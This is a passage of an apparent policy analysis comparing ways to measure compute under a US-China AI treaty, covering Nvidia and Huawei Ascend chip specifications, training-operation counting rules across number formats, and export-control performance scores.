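# Choosing the unit for an AI compute treaty when the two sides use different chips

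## What a compute cap has to measure

A compute cap limits the computing power that a state, or the companies on its territory, may use for artificial intelligence. The idea borrows from arms control, where states have long agreed limits on countable hardware such as missiles. It has some appeal for AI because developers of the most capable models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can supply. A cap shared by the United States and China would have to cover chips from both Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market, and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company whose Ascend series includes China's most powerful domestic AI chips. The two companies' chips differ in speed, memory, networking and power consumption, so the choice of what to count determines how much each side may own.

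Suppose two states each promise to hold no more AI compute than the other. One owns 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and the other wants to match it with Huawei's Ascend 910C. If the treaty counts chips, the second state may install 100,000. If it counts memory, the limit is 150,000, because a B200 carries 192 gigabytes and a 910C carries 128. If it counts peak arithmetic speed in a common 16-bit number format, the limit is about 320,000. All three are reasonable readings of the promise. The chip specifications come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

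The gap is wider in actual production. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. When Epoch AI converts both totals to the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If a treaty let Huawei match Nvidia's annual output, Huawei could therefore grow about fourfold if the treaty counted chips and roughly 25-fold if it counted H100-equivalents.

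### The situation in late 2026

China is moving towards domestic AI hardware, though unevenly. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). But the leading Chinese laboratories still build their flagship models on Nvidia hardware, Hindustan Times reported in November, and many of them use it through data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. According to the same report, DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, is training its next flagship model on Ascend chips. If that succeeds, it will be strong evidence that a Chinese fleet can do frontier training without American parts, but the claim rests on unnamed sources and the model has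 not been released.

The United States and China have not yet negotiated over compute, so evidence about units has to come from proposals, export-control rules and older arms-control treaties. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because neither includes verification or enforcement. The channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi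 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of these accounts mentions a compute cap, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

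### The hardware

Engineers use the word "chip" loosely, sometimes for a single piece of silicon (a die) and sometimes for the finished device (a package). The chips that matter here are accelerators, which are packages built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. As Epoch AI describes it, one or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory. The Ascend chip in Huawei's current systems also has two logic dies and eight stacks, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Huawei engineers wrote with the company SiliconFlow. A treaty that left "chip" undefined would invite a dispute, because counting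 logic dies instead of packages would double the total for either of these chips. From here on, "chip" means the whole package.

The speed of a chip's logic is measured in operations per second. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and accelerators are fast enough that their speed is usually given in petaFLOP per second, or 10^15 operations per second. Specification sheets list the peak speed, but chips fall short of it whenever their arithmetic units wait for data. Memory is therefore rated separately by capacity, which is how much it holds, and bandwidth, which is how fast data moves in and out.

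Speed also depends on the number format, which is how a chip stores each number. BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take less space and a chip can process more of them at once. Huawei rates its Ascend 950 at 1 petaFLOP per second in FP8 and 2 in FP4. Not every chip handles every format. The 910C works in FP16, BF16 and INT8 (eight-bit whole numbers) but has no native FP8.

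No single chip can train a large model, so the links between chips matter too. Manufacturers use their fastest links to join a group of chips into a scale-up domain, which works almost as one machine, and then connect these domains through a slower network. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 B200 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910C chips across 16 racks, four of which hold only communication equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, a B200 can send 7,200 gigabits per second within its domain and a 910C can send 2,800, but each can send only 400 outside it.

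A chip's usefulness depends on the job. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on huge quantities of data until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model in two stages, prefill, in which the model reads the user's prompt, and decode, in which it produces the answer piece by piece. Zuo and colleagues observe that arithmetic speed typically limits training, while memory bandwidth often limits decode. Huawei has designed two chips around this difference. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT share the same compute die and have identical arithmetic ratings, so they would count the same under a cap in operations per second. But the 950PR, meant for prefill, has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, while the 950DT, meant for decode and training, has 4.0.

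### Stock, rate and use

A compute cap could limit a stock, a rate or a use. A stock is the hardware a state holds, measured in chips, square millimeters of silicon or gigabytes of memory. A rate is the number of operations that hardware could perform each second. A use is the computation done for a particular task, most often measured as the total number of operations in one training run.

Caps on stock and rate are similar in practice. Nobody can inspect a nation's operations per second directly, so inspectors enforcing a rate cap would probably count chips and multiply each type by an agreed rating. A cap on use instead limits the operations in a training run, which equal the fleet's peak rate, times the share of that peak the run achieves, times the run's duration. Suppose the limit is 10^27 operations per run, a round number chosen for illustration, and both sides achieve 40 percent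 of their peak in BF16. A state with 100,000 B200 chips reaches the limit in about 116 days, while a state with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs needs about 371. Both comply, but the first state can complete three such runs in succession before the second completes one. A cap on stock or rate, however, does not limit the size of any single run, because the owner of a small fleet can run it for longer.

A stock cap also needs a rule for which country's stock a chip counts towards, because China uses rented Nvidia hardware. A count by territory would assign a data center in Malaysia to Malaysia, while a count by user would assign much of it to China. US export controls have already moved towards the second approach. A rule of November 16, 2026 requires overseas data centers that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users, Global News reported. China's foreign ministry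 called the rule economic coercion, and a unilateral restriction is no model for a mutual agreement, but a count by user would need the same information.

### Fairness, measurability and gaming

Here, "fair" means only that equal amounts of a unit allow roughly equal training throughput, the rate of useful work on training. The standard is training because training produces the new and more capable models that a cap would presumably aim to slow. Fairness matters politically because, as *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues, China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. A unit that favored Nvidia's designs would put China in that position even if the caps looked equal.

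A fair unit does not by itself make a treaty fair, because the parties could still agree on unequal limits, say two to one. Washington may not want parity. In the interview The Straits Times covered, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. But even with unequal limits, the parties would need a unit in which two to one meant roughly twice the training capacity, or they would not know how large an advantage they had agreed to.

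The second requirement is measurability, meaning that the other side must be able to check the count. Satellites can photograph traces of some quantities, others require an inspector in the building, and some are recorded only in the operator's logs.

A unit must also make it hard for chip designers to raise capability without raising the count. Designers do respond to such rules; Nvidia developed its H20 chip specifically to comply with American export limits, as The Korea Times notes. Even without a treaty, one of a chip's speed ratings can rise while another stays the same. Between its 2025 and 2026 announcements, Huawei doubled the planned FP4 speed of its Ascend 960PR from 4 to 8 petaFLOPs per second but left the FP8 figure at 2. That increase would not have counted toward a cap measured in FP8 operations. Huawei had commercial reasons, and the extra speed is for inference, but a designer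 under a cap could also raise one rating and not the other.

Fairness lends itself to a number. The efficiency gap of a unit is the training throughput that the Nvidia fleet gets from each unit, divided by the throughput that the Ascend fleet gets:

**Efficiency gap = (T_N ÷ M_N) ÷ (T_A ÷ M_A)**

Here T is a fleet's training throughput, M is the amount of the unit in the fleet, and the subscripts N and A stand for Nvidia and Ascend. A value of 1 means that equal caps would give both sides the same training throughput. A value of 2 means that the Nvidia side would have twice as much as the Ascend side, and a value of 0.5 means the reverse.

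With peak BF16 speed as a proxy for training throughput, the efficiency gap of a chip count is 2,500 ÷ 780, or about 3.2. If the treaty instead counts scale-up systems built from the same chips, the gap is 180 ÷ 300, or 0.6, and the advantage passes to the Ascend side. One CloudMatrix 384 delivers 300 petaFLOPs per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, and an NVL72 rack delivers 180. The CloudMatrix has five times as many chips, which more than makes up for each being a third as fast.

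Peak speed only approximates the useful work a chip does. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's customers turn a larger share of peak speed into useful work than Huawei's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. If so, every efficiency gap between the two companies' chips grows in proportion.

### The reference fleets

Two imaginary reference fleets serve as fixed examples for comparing units. One has 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips in GB200 NVL72 racks, and the other has 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips in CloudMatrix 384 systems. The Nvidia fleet fills about 1,390 racks. The Ascend fleet makes up about 260 systems of 16 racks each, or nearly 4,200 racks. In BF16, the Nvidia fleet has a peak of 250 exaFLOPs per second (an exaFLOP is 1,000 petaFLOPs) and the Ascend fleet has a peak of 78. The Nvidia fleet has 19.2 petabytes of memory and the Ascend fleet has 12.8.

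Assuming equal numbers of chips keeps the arithmetic simple but does not reflect what either country owns. Real fleets are also mixed, especially in China, where developers use Ascend chips, older Nvidia models and rented capacity. The table compares the two reference chips with other models that either side could plausibly bring under a cap in 2026 or 2027.

| Chip | BF16 (petaFLOP/s) | FP8 (petaFLOP/s) | FP4 (petaFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links (TB/s) | Release |
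|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99§ | 1.98§ | no | 80§ | 3.35§ | 0.9§ | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99§ | 1.98§ | no | 141§ | 4.8§ | 0.9§ | 2024§ |
| Nvidia B200 (in GB200) | 2.5 | 5§ | 10§ | 192 | 8.0 | 1.8 | late 2024§ |
| Nvidia VR200 †‡ | – | – | 35 training, 50 inference | 288 | – | – | due Q4 2026 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 | no (INT8: 1.5) | no | 128 | 3.2 | 0.78 | Q1 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR ‡ | – | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Q1 2026 |
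| Ascend 950DT †‡ | – | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 | 2.0 | due Q4 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT †‡ | – | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 | due Q1 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR †‡ | – | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 2.2 | due Q3 2027 |

† marks items that have been announced but have no confirmed shipments. ‡ marks figures that come only from the manufacturer. § marks commonly cited figures that a negotiator would want to check against Nvidia's data sheet. – means that no published figure is given here.

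The 950 and 960 rows and the VR200 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, which reports what Huawei presented in September 2026. The INT8 speed of the 910C is inferred from the efficiency ratios that Zuo and colleagues published.

Several entries in the table are less certain than they look. Some manufacturers add up link speeds in both directions, while others quote one direction. The Nvidia figures in the table are two-way totals. Huawei's probably are too, because it lists 784 gigabytes per second for the 910C without giving a direction, and other reports put the chip's one-way speed at 350. Memory can also vary within one model name. Huawei lists the 950DT with 144 gigabytes, but Epoch AI bases part of its production estimate on a 96-gigabyte version. Release dates change as well. In April, slides from Huawei (2026)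 still listed the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, but by September the company had moved the 960DT to three quarters earlier.

Counting arithmetic is harder because none of the speed columns has a figure for all nine chips, or even for all five of Huawei's. The 910C has no FP8 or FP4 rating because it lacks those formats, and Huawei's roadmap lists no BF16 rating for the 950 and 960 chips, although they support the format.

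## Counting training operations across number formats

A cap on training operations avoids some of the gaps in that table because it limits the arithmetic in a training run and doesn't require a speed rating for any chip. It still requires a rule for comparing number formats. A 4-bit operation uses fewer hardware resources and is less precise than a 16-bit one, and only the Nvidia reference fleet can perform 4-bit operations natively.

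### Estimating the operations in a run

Developers usually estimate the operations in a run from the size of the model and the amount of text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. It takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size: one traces the error back to the layer's inputs, and the other finds the correction to the layer's parameters. Each costs another two operations per parameter, so the total is six:

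**Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

For example, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that Nvidia tested its 4-bit format by training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (12 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

The formula is an approximation because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, the result also depends on which parameters are counted. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token, and a training corpus of 25 trillion tokens. One pass over that corpus takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations if the formula uses active parameters, and ten times as many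 if it uses all of them. A treaty would have to specify that the formula uses active parameters.

Developers can also estimate the total from the hardware by multiplying peak speed, share of peak and duration, as described earlier. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines under the EU's AI Act describe both methods, and the two can give different totals. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass, which can raise the number of operations performed from six per parameter per token to eight. A treaty that counted this repeated work would tend to penalize the Ascend fleet, which has less memory per chip.

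Drafters also have to distinguish the total number of operations from the rate at which they are performed. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary of the EU guidelines by the law firm WilmerHale, defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", which is a rate.

### Short formats and the chips that support them

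A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, compared with at most 65,536 for a 16-bit number. In the most common 4-bit layout, the values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Rounding a model's parameters and error signals to so few values loses information, so an operation on the rounded numbers tends to contribute less to training.

To limit the loss, 4-bit formats group numbers into blocks that share a scale factor, so a block of very small numbers can use the format's whole range. MXFP4, an open industry format, has one scale factor for every 32 numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 has one for every 16, plus another for the whole matrix. Huawei's HiF4 uses blocks of 64 with three levels of scaling. With its share of the block's scale factors, each number takes 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 bits in the other two.

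Developers accept FP4's lower precision because it is faster. Nvidia rates FP4 arithmetic at four times the speed of BF16 on its GB200 chips and six times on the newer GB300. But a chip needs dedicated circuits to gain that speed. Without them, it can only emulate FP4 by rounding the numbers and then multiplying them in a longer format, which loses precision without making the arithmetic faster.

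Because the Ascend 910C lacks FP8 and FP4, its owners would normally train in 16 bits. According to Tom's Hardware, the 950 series adds FP8, MXFP8 (a block-scaled version of FP8), Huawei's own 8-bit format HiF8, and MXFP4. The 960 series adds HiF4. It is somewhat unclear when 4-bit support arrived. Huawei had scheduled the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, but Huawei engineers wrote in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) that no Ascend chip yet supported MXFP4 or HiF4 natively.

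### Three counting rules

The simplest rule is a raw count, in which every operation counts as one whatever its format. A bit-weighted count weights each operation by its format's length in bits divided by 16, so an FP16 operation counts as one, an FP8 operation as half and an FP4 operation as a quarter.

Another rule comes from a draft treaty by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have states calculate both the raw total of operations and the FP16 equivalent, and count whichever is higher. The table applies all three rules to Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run, as if all its operations used a single format.

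| Format of the run | Raw count | Bit-weighted count | MIRI count |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14.4 × 10^23 | 14.4 × 10^23 |
| FP16 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| FP8 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| FP4 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |

The MIRI count uses the higher of the raw total and the FP16 equivalent. Formats below 16 bits get no discount, because their raw total is always higher. Above 16 bits the FP16 equivalent is higher, so a run in FP32 counts double. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, so the example run would be legal in FP16 but not in FP32.

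The FP32 row depends on an assumption about what "equivalent" means. The draft's article on definitions gives no formula for converting operations, but it weights chips by bit length when it defines their capacity, so the table weights operations the same way. If "equivalent" meant equally valuable for training, FP32 operations would get little or no extra weight, and operations in short formats would still count in full.

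A treaty would also have to say which number's bit length counts. When an Nvidia chip multiplies FP4 numbers, it adds up the products in FP32, so a careless definition could classify the same operation as 4-bit or 32-bit. Under a bit-weighted count, an operator with older chips could also round numbers to four bits, multiply them in BF16 and report the operations as FP4 to lower its total. The sensible rule is to use the format in which numbers enter the multiplication circuit.

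MIRI's thresholds are low because its draft treaty is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence. The draft bans training above 10^24 operations, bans further training of existing models above 10^23, and requires monitoring and approval for any run above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have covered it. A treaty with a more modest aim could use the same counting rule with higher thresholds.

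For some recent models, the choice of counting rule matters more than a modest change in the threshold. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super in NVFP4 using 1.8 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds the MIRI limit under either a raw count or the MIRI count. If 15 percent of the arithmetic stayed in BF16, as in Nvidia's published recipe, the bit-weighted count would be about 0.65 × 10^24, and the run would be legal.

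### What low precision costs

The fairer rule depends on how much a short-format operation contributes to training. Bit weighting is right if an FP4 operation contributes a quarter as much as a BF16 operation, but a raw count is more accurate if the FP4 operation contributes almost as much.

Several teams have compared the results of training the same model in a short format and a longer one. Huawei engineers tested HiF8 (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning*), and Taghian and colleagues tested HiF4. Both groups simulated the formats because they had no chips that supported them. Nvidia tested NVFP4 on its own hardware, and researchers from Nvidia, Red Hat and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria published improved NVFP4 recipes in October (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*). In the table, loss and perplexity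 both measure a model's errors in predicting text, so lower is better.

| Study | Format | Model | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | HiF8 | 6.7 billion parameters | 21.3 billion | Perplexity 12.99 to 13.14, against 13.06 in FP16 |
| Luo and colleagues | HiF8 | 13 billion | 14.8 billion | Perplexity 12.54, against 12.62 in FP16 |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Final loss about 1.5% above FP8 |
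| Taghian and colleagues | HiF4 | 8 billion | 50 billion | Loss 0.85% above BF16 |
| Taghian and colleagues | HiF4 | 30 billion, mixture of experts | 50 billion | Loss 0.88% above BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Loss less than 1.2% above BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 30 billion, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | Loss less than 0.81% above BF16 |

Eight-bit training barely reduced model quality in these tests. Luo and colleagues attribute the small differences in their larger models to random variation between runs. Their runs were short, but FP8 has since become a standard training format, and Nvidia used it as the baseline for judging NVFP4.

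Four-bit training visibly raises a model's loss, but the harm to test scores is less obvious. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, when trained in four bits and 62.62 percent when trained in FP8. The four-bit version did better on grade-school mathematics (92.27 against 89.08) and worse on coding (56.67 against 59.52). Taghian and colleagues found that HiF4 lowered the average score on seven tests by 0.24 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.18 points for the larger one.

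Huawei's results should be treated with more caution than Nvidia's because the runs were so short. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, three times the length of the HiF4 runs, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Their successful runs kept the last 15 percent of the network in BF16. Taghian and colleagues converted nearly all layers to HiF4, and nobody has shown that training would remain stable with that setup over a run of normal length.

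Nvidia now uses NVFP4 recipes to train much larger models, including the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 55 billion active parameters. This is good evidence that 4-bit training can remain stable at scale, though it does not show how much the same model would have gained from BF16.

Another Nvidia experiment gives a rough estimate of how much extra training makes up for the lost precision. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens finished about 1.5 percent above the BF16 loss in NVFP4 and about 2.5 percent above it in MXFP4. The MXFP4 version needed 36 percent more tokens to match the NVFP4 version, so closing a gap of one percentage point took about a third more training at that model size. Agrusa and colleagues' best recipe left a gap of up to 1.2 points on the same kind of model. At the same rate, closing that gap would take a little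 over 40 percent more training, so an operation in that run was worth about 0.7 of a BF16 operation.

This is a crude extrapolation from one model size. The last part of the gap may take more training to close, though developers can narrow it by switching to BF16 near the end of a run. Even so, the true figure would have to be very far from 0.7 to justify a weight of a quarter.

### Which fleet each rule favors

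The efficiency gap from the previous section also applies to a cap on use if we replace throughput with the useful training from each counted operation. Under a raw count, the gap is 1 if both fleets train in BF16. If the Nvidia fleet switches to NVFP4, the gap falls to about 0.7, a slight disadvantage that its owners would accept only to train faster. The MIRI count gives the same result, since neither fleet would do most of its training in FP32.

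A bit-weighted count favors Nvidia. With 85 percent of the arithmetic in FP4 and the rest in BF16, an average operation counts as 0.36 of a BF16 operation but is worth 0.7 of one, so Nvidia's fleet gets about 1.9 times as much training per counted unit as a fleet using BF16. Training in FP8 would bring that ratio close to 2 with less risk. The Ascend fleet could get part of the discount only by training in INT8, for which researchers have developed methods. A fleet of Ascend 950s would face a much smaller gap because both sides could use FP8. If both used 4-bit formats, Nvidia would keep an advantage as long as Huawei had only MXFP4, which needed 36 percent more tokens to match the loss of Nvidia's NVFP4.

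Bit weighting is a reasonable way to measure the burden on hardware. On a B200, an FP4 operation takes about a quarter of the time of a BF16 operation, as the weighting implies. But a cap on training operations is meant to limit the model that the run produces, and the time saved is irrelevant to that.

None of these rules limits how fast either side can train. The run of 10^27 operations that took the Nvidia fleet 116 days in BF16 would take about 42 days with 85 percent of the work in FP4, if the chips still achieved 40 percent of their peak. The Ascend fleet would still need 371 days. A raw count therefore measures the size of each run the same way for both sides, but the side with the Nvidia fleet could complete far more runs in a year.

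### Thresholds in existing law

Lawmakers have so far chosen raw counts. The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers and does not weight operations by the numbers' bit length. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations counts as general-purpose if it can also generate text, images or video. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts both integer and floating-point operations. The difference could matter for the Ascend 910C, because training in INT8 would count in full in California, but a literal reading of the EU definition would exclude the integer arithmetic.

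The laws also differ in what they count as training. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. The EU guidelines also include generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

Both laws use the threshold to decide which developers have extra duties, so an imperfect count does limited harm. A company can also contest the EU's presumption by showing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). By contrast, a treaty cap would prohibit any training run above it, and a state that exceeded the cap could hardly excuse the breach by showing that the model was weak.

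### Whether operations predict capability

Researchers disagree about whether training operations are a good proxy for what a model can do. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and that developers can estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. They recommended it as a first filter to trigger closer scrutiny, not as the only basis for regulation.

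Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between training compute and performance is too unstable for fixed thresholds. Better data and algorithms let small new models outperform much larger old ones, so a threshold that identifies the most capable models one year can soon stop doing so. She also pointed to techniques that improve a model after its main training run using little extra training compute.

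Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict capabilities before training, so they settle for compute as a proxy. Their draft compensates by letting a technical body change the thresholds, restricting research on better algorithms and limiting larger runs to approved techniques. This is a serious concession to Hooker's point, because asking governments to accept controls on research to keep the count meaningful is a much bigger political request than asking them to accept a count alone.

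The objection is weaker if the aim is parity. When a new algorithm becomes public, both sides can get more from the same number of operations, and the cap still limits them equally. The cap fails as a measure of parity when one side keeps a better method secret or has better data, because no count of operations can correct for those advantages.

The formula leaves out more of the work in newer training methods. In reinforcement learning, a model first writes trial answers and then learns from some of them. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter. If the model writes ten tokens for every one it trains on, the writing takes 20 operations per parameter and the training takes six, so a count limited to the training step would miss more than three-quarters of the total. The MIRI draft names reinforcement learning as training, but it defines a training run as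 a process that optimizes a model's parameters. Synthetic data that a different model wrote beforehand seems to fall outside that wording, so a state could use far more than 10^24 operations to produce excellent training text and still comply with the limit when training on it. The EU's broader definition closes this gap.

Neither approach covers the operations that a finished model uses to answer questions. Models that reason at length before answering can perform better with no additional training. The side with the faster fleet can run more of this reasoning, an advantage that a cap on training operations does not remove.

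### Records and access

A count of training operations is hard to check from a distance. Satellite images can show that a data center exists, but not how many tokens a model processed or whether two months of activity were one large run or several small ones. The other side would need the operator's records or access to the run itself.

The records would have to include at least the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. A bit-weighted count would also require the format of each layer at each stage, which can change during a run, for example if a developer switches from NVFP4 to BF16 near the end. A raw count would not require format records, which is another reason to prefer it, but it would still involve some uncertainty. A study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes the difficulty of estimating compute for complex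 architectures and the need for standard methods.

Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run above 10^22 operations would first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. Few companies would readily show a rival state their training code, and this reluctance may be a larger obstacle than number formats.

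Inspectors cannot approve a run they do not know about, so Scher and colleagues also limit hardware. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. They estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, which is consistent with training in FP8 at half of peak speed. At that rate, a hidden cluster of this size would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, or about four years in BF16. How much protection the hardware limit provides therefore depends on the number format, even though the MIRI count does not.

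## Peak ratings and delivered throughput

The MIRI draft sets its hardware limit in H100s, so anyone applying it to a Chinese data center must first decide how many H100s an Ascend chip is worth. The simplest way is to compare the chips' peak speeds. American export officials have turned that comparison into a formula, and researchers who estimate China's computing power often use a similar one.

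### The export-control score

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates accelerators by Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

A multiply-accumulate, or MAC, is the multiply-and-add step that makes up most of a model's arithmetic. MacTOPS is the number of MACs, in trillions, that a chip can theoretically perform per second. The TPP formula doubles this number because each MAC counts as two operations. In practice, TPP is the advertised speed in teraFLOPs per second (a teraFLOP is 10^12 operations) times the number of bits.

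The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied, whatever format the chip uses for the sum. If a chip handles several formats, the exporter calculates a score for each and the highest one counts. The speed is the chip's dense rate, which excludes any gain from skipping zeros.

The H100's 989 teraFLOPs per second in BF16 give it a TPP of 15,824. The version of the MIRI draft on the website If Anyone Builds It rounds the speed up to 990, which gives a TPP of 15,840. The same text also gives 15,840 as the combined speed of 16 H100s in teraFLOPs per second. The numbers match because both calculations multiply 990 by 16, which is the number of bits in the TPP calculation and the number of chips in the combined speed.

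| Chip | TPP from 16-bit speed | TPP from 8-bit speed | TPP from 4-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | no format |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 36,000 | – | 54,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,480 | about 12,000 (INT8) | no format |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960PR (announced) | – | 16,000 | 32,000 |

The B300 row is based on Epoch AI's figure of 13.5 petaFLOPs per second in FP4 and the assumption that BF16 runs at a sixth of that speed, the ratio Nvidia gives for the GB300.

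On most of these chips, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, so the TPP score stays about the same in every format. The B300 and the 960PR have extra speed in FP4, which raises their TPP. A B300 would therefore use up 35 percent more of a TPP quota than a B200, even if its owner trained only in BF16.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed two attempts to write this formula. Its first version, in October 2022, multiplied bit length by "TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. Companies objected that the industry had no agreed definition of an operation, and one pointed out that programmable chips have no inherent calculating capability to rate. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS accepted that the term was ambiguous. It considered publishing a guide but instead rewrote the rule with help from a technical advisory committee.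 BIS could make that change alone within a year, but treaty parties would have to agree on it, and by then each would know which reading favored its own chips.

### A newer chip with a lower score

The Ascend 950DT scores 8,000, 36 percent less than the older 910C. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) notes the drop in Huawei's roadmap and suggests that Huawei might be struggling to produce advanced chips domestically.

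The chip's size explains most of the decline. Both chips have two logic dies, but Epoch AI estimates that each die shrank from about 665 square millimeters to about 400, a 40 percent drop that slightly exceeds the drop in the score. Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve manufacturing yield, the share of dies that work. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while Huawei probably depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for the 950. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, which makes them especially expensive on a less mature production line. Huawei also used some of the smaller die for circuits that make the chip easier to program.

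The 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C but could train models faster. It performs 1,000 teraFLOPs per second in FP8, while the 910C has to work in 16 bits at 780, and the 950DT also has faster memory. Since FP8 training reduces model quality only slightly, the 950DT could do about 28 percent more useful work per second while using 36 percent less of a TPP quota. An owner of 100,000 910Cs could replace them with 156,000 950DTs under the same cap and double the fleet's training speed on paper.

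TPP has this flaw because it is a bit-weighted count expressed as a rate, so it undercounts training in short formats.

### Converting fleets to H100s

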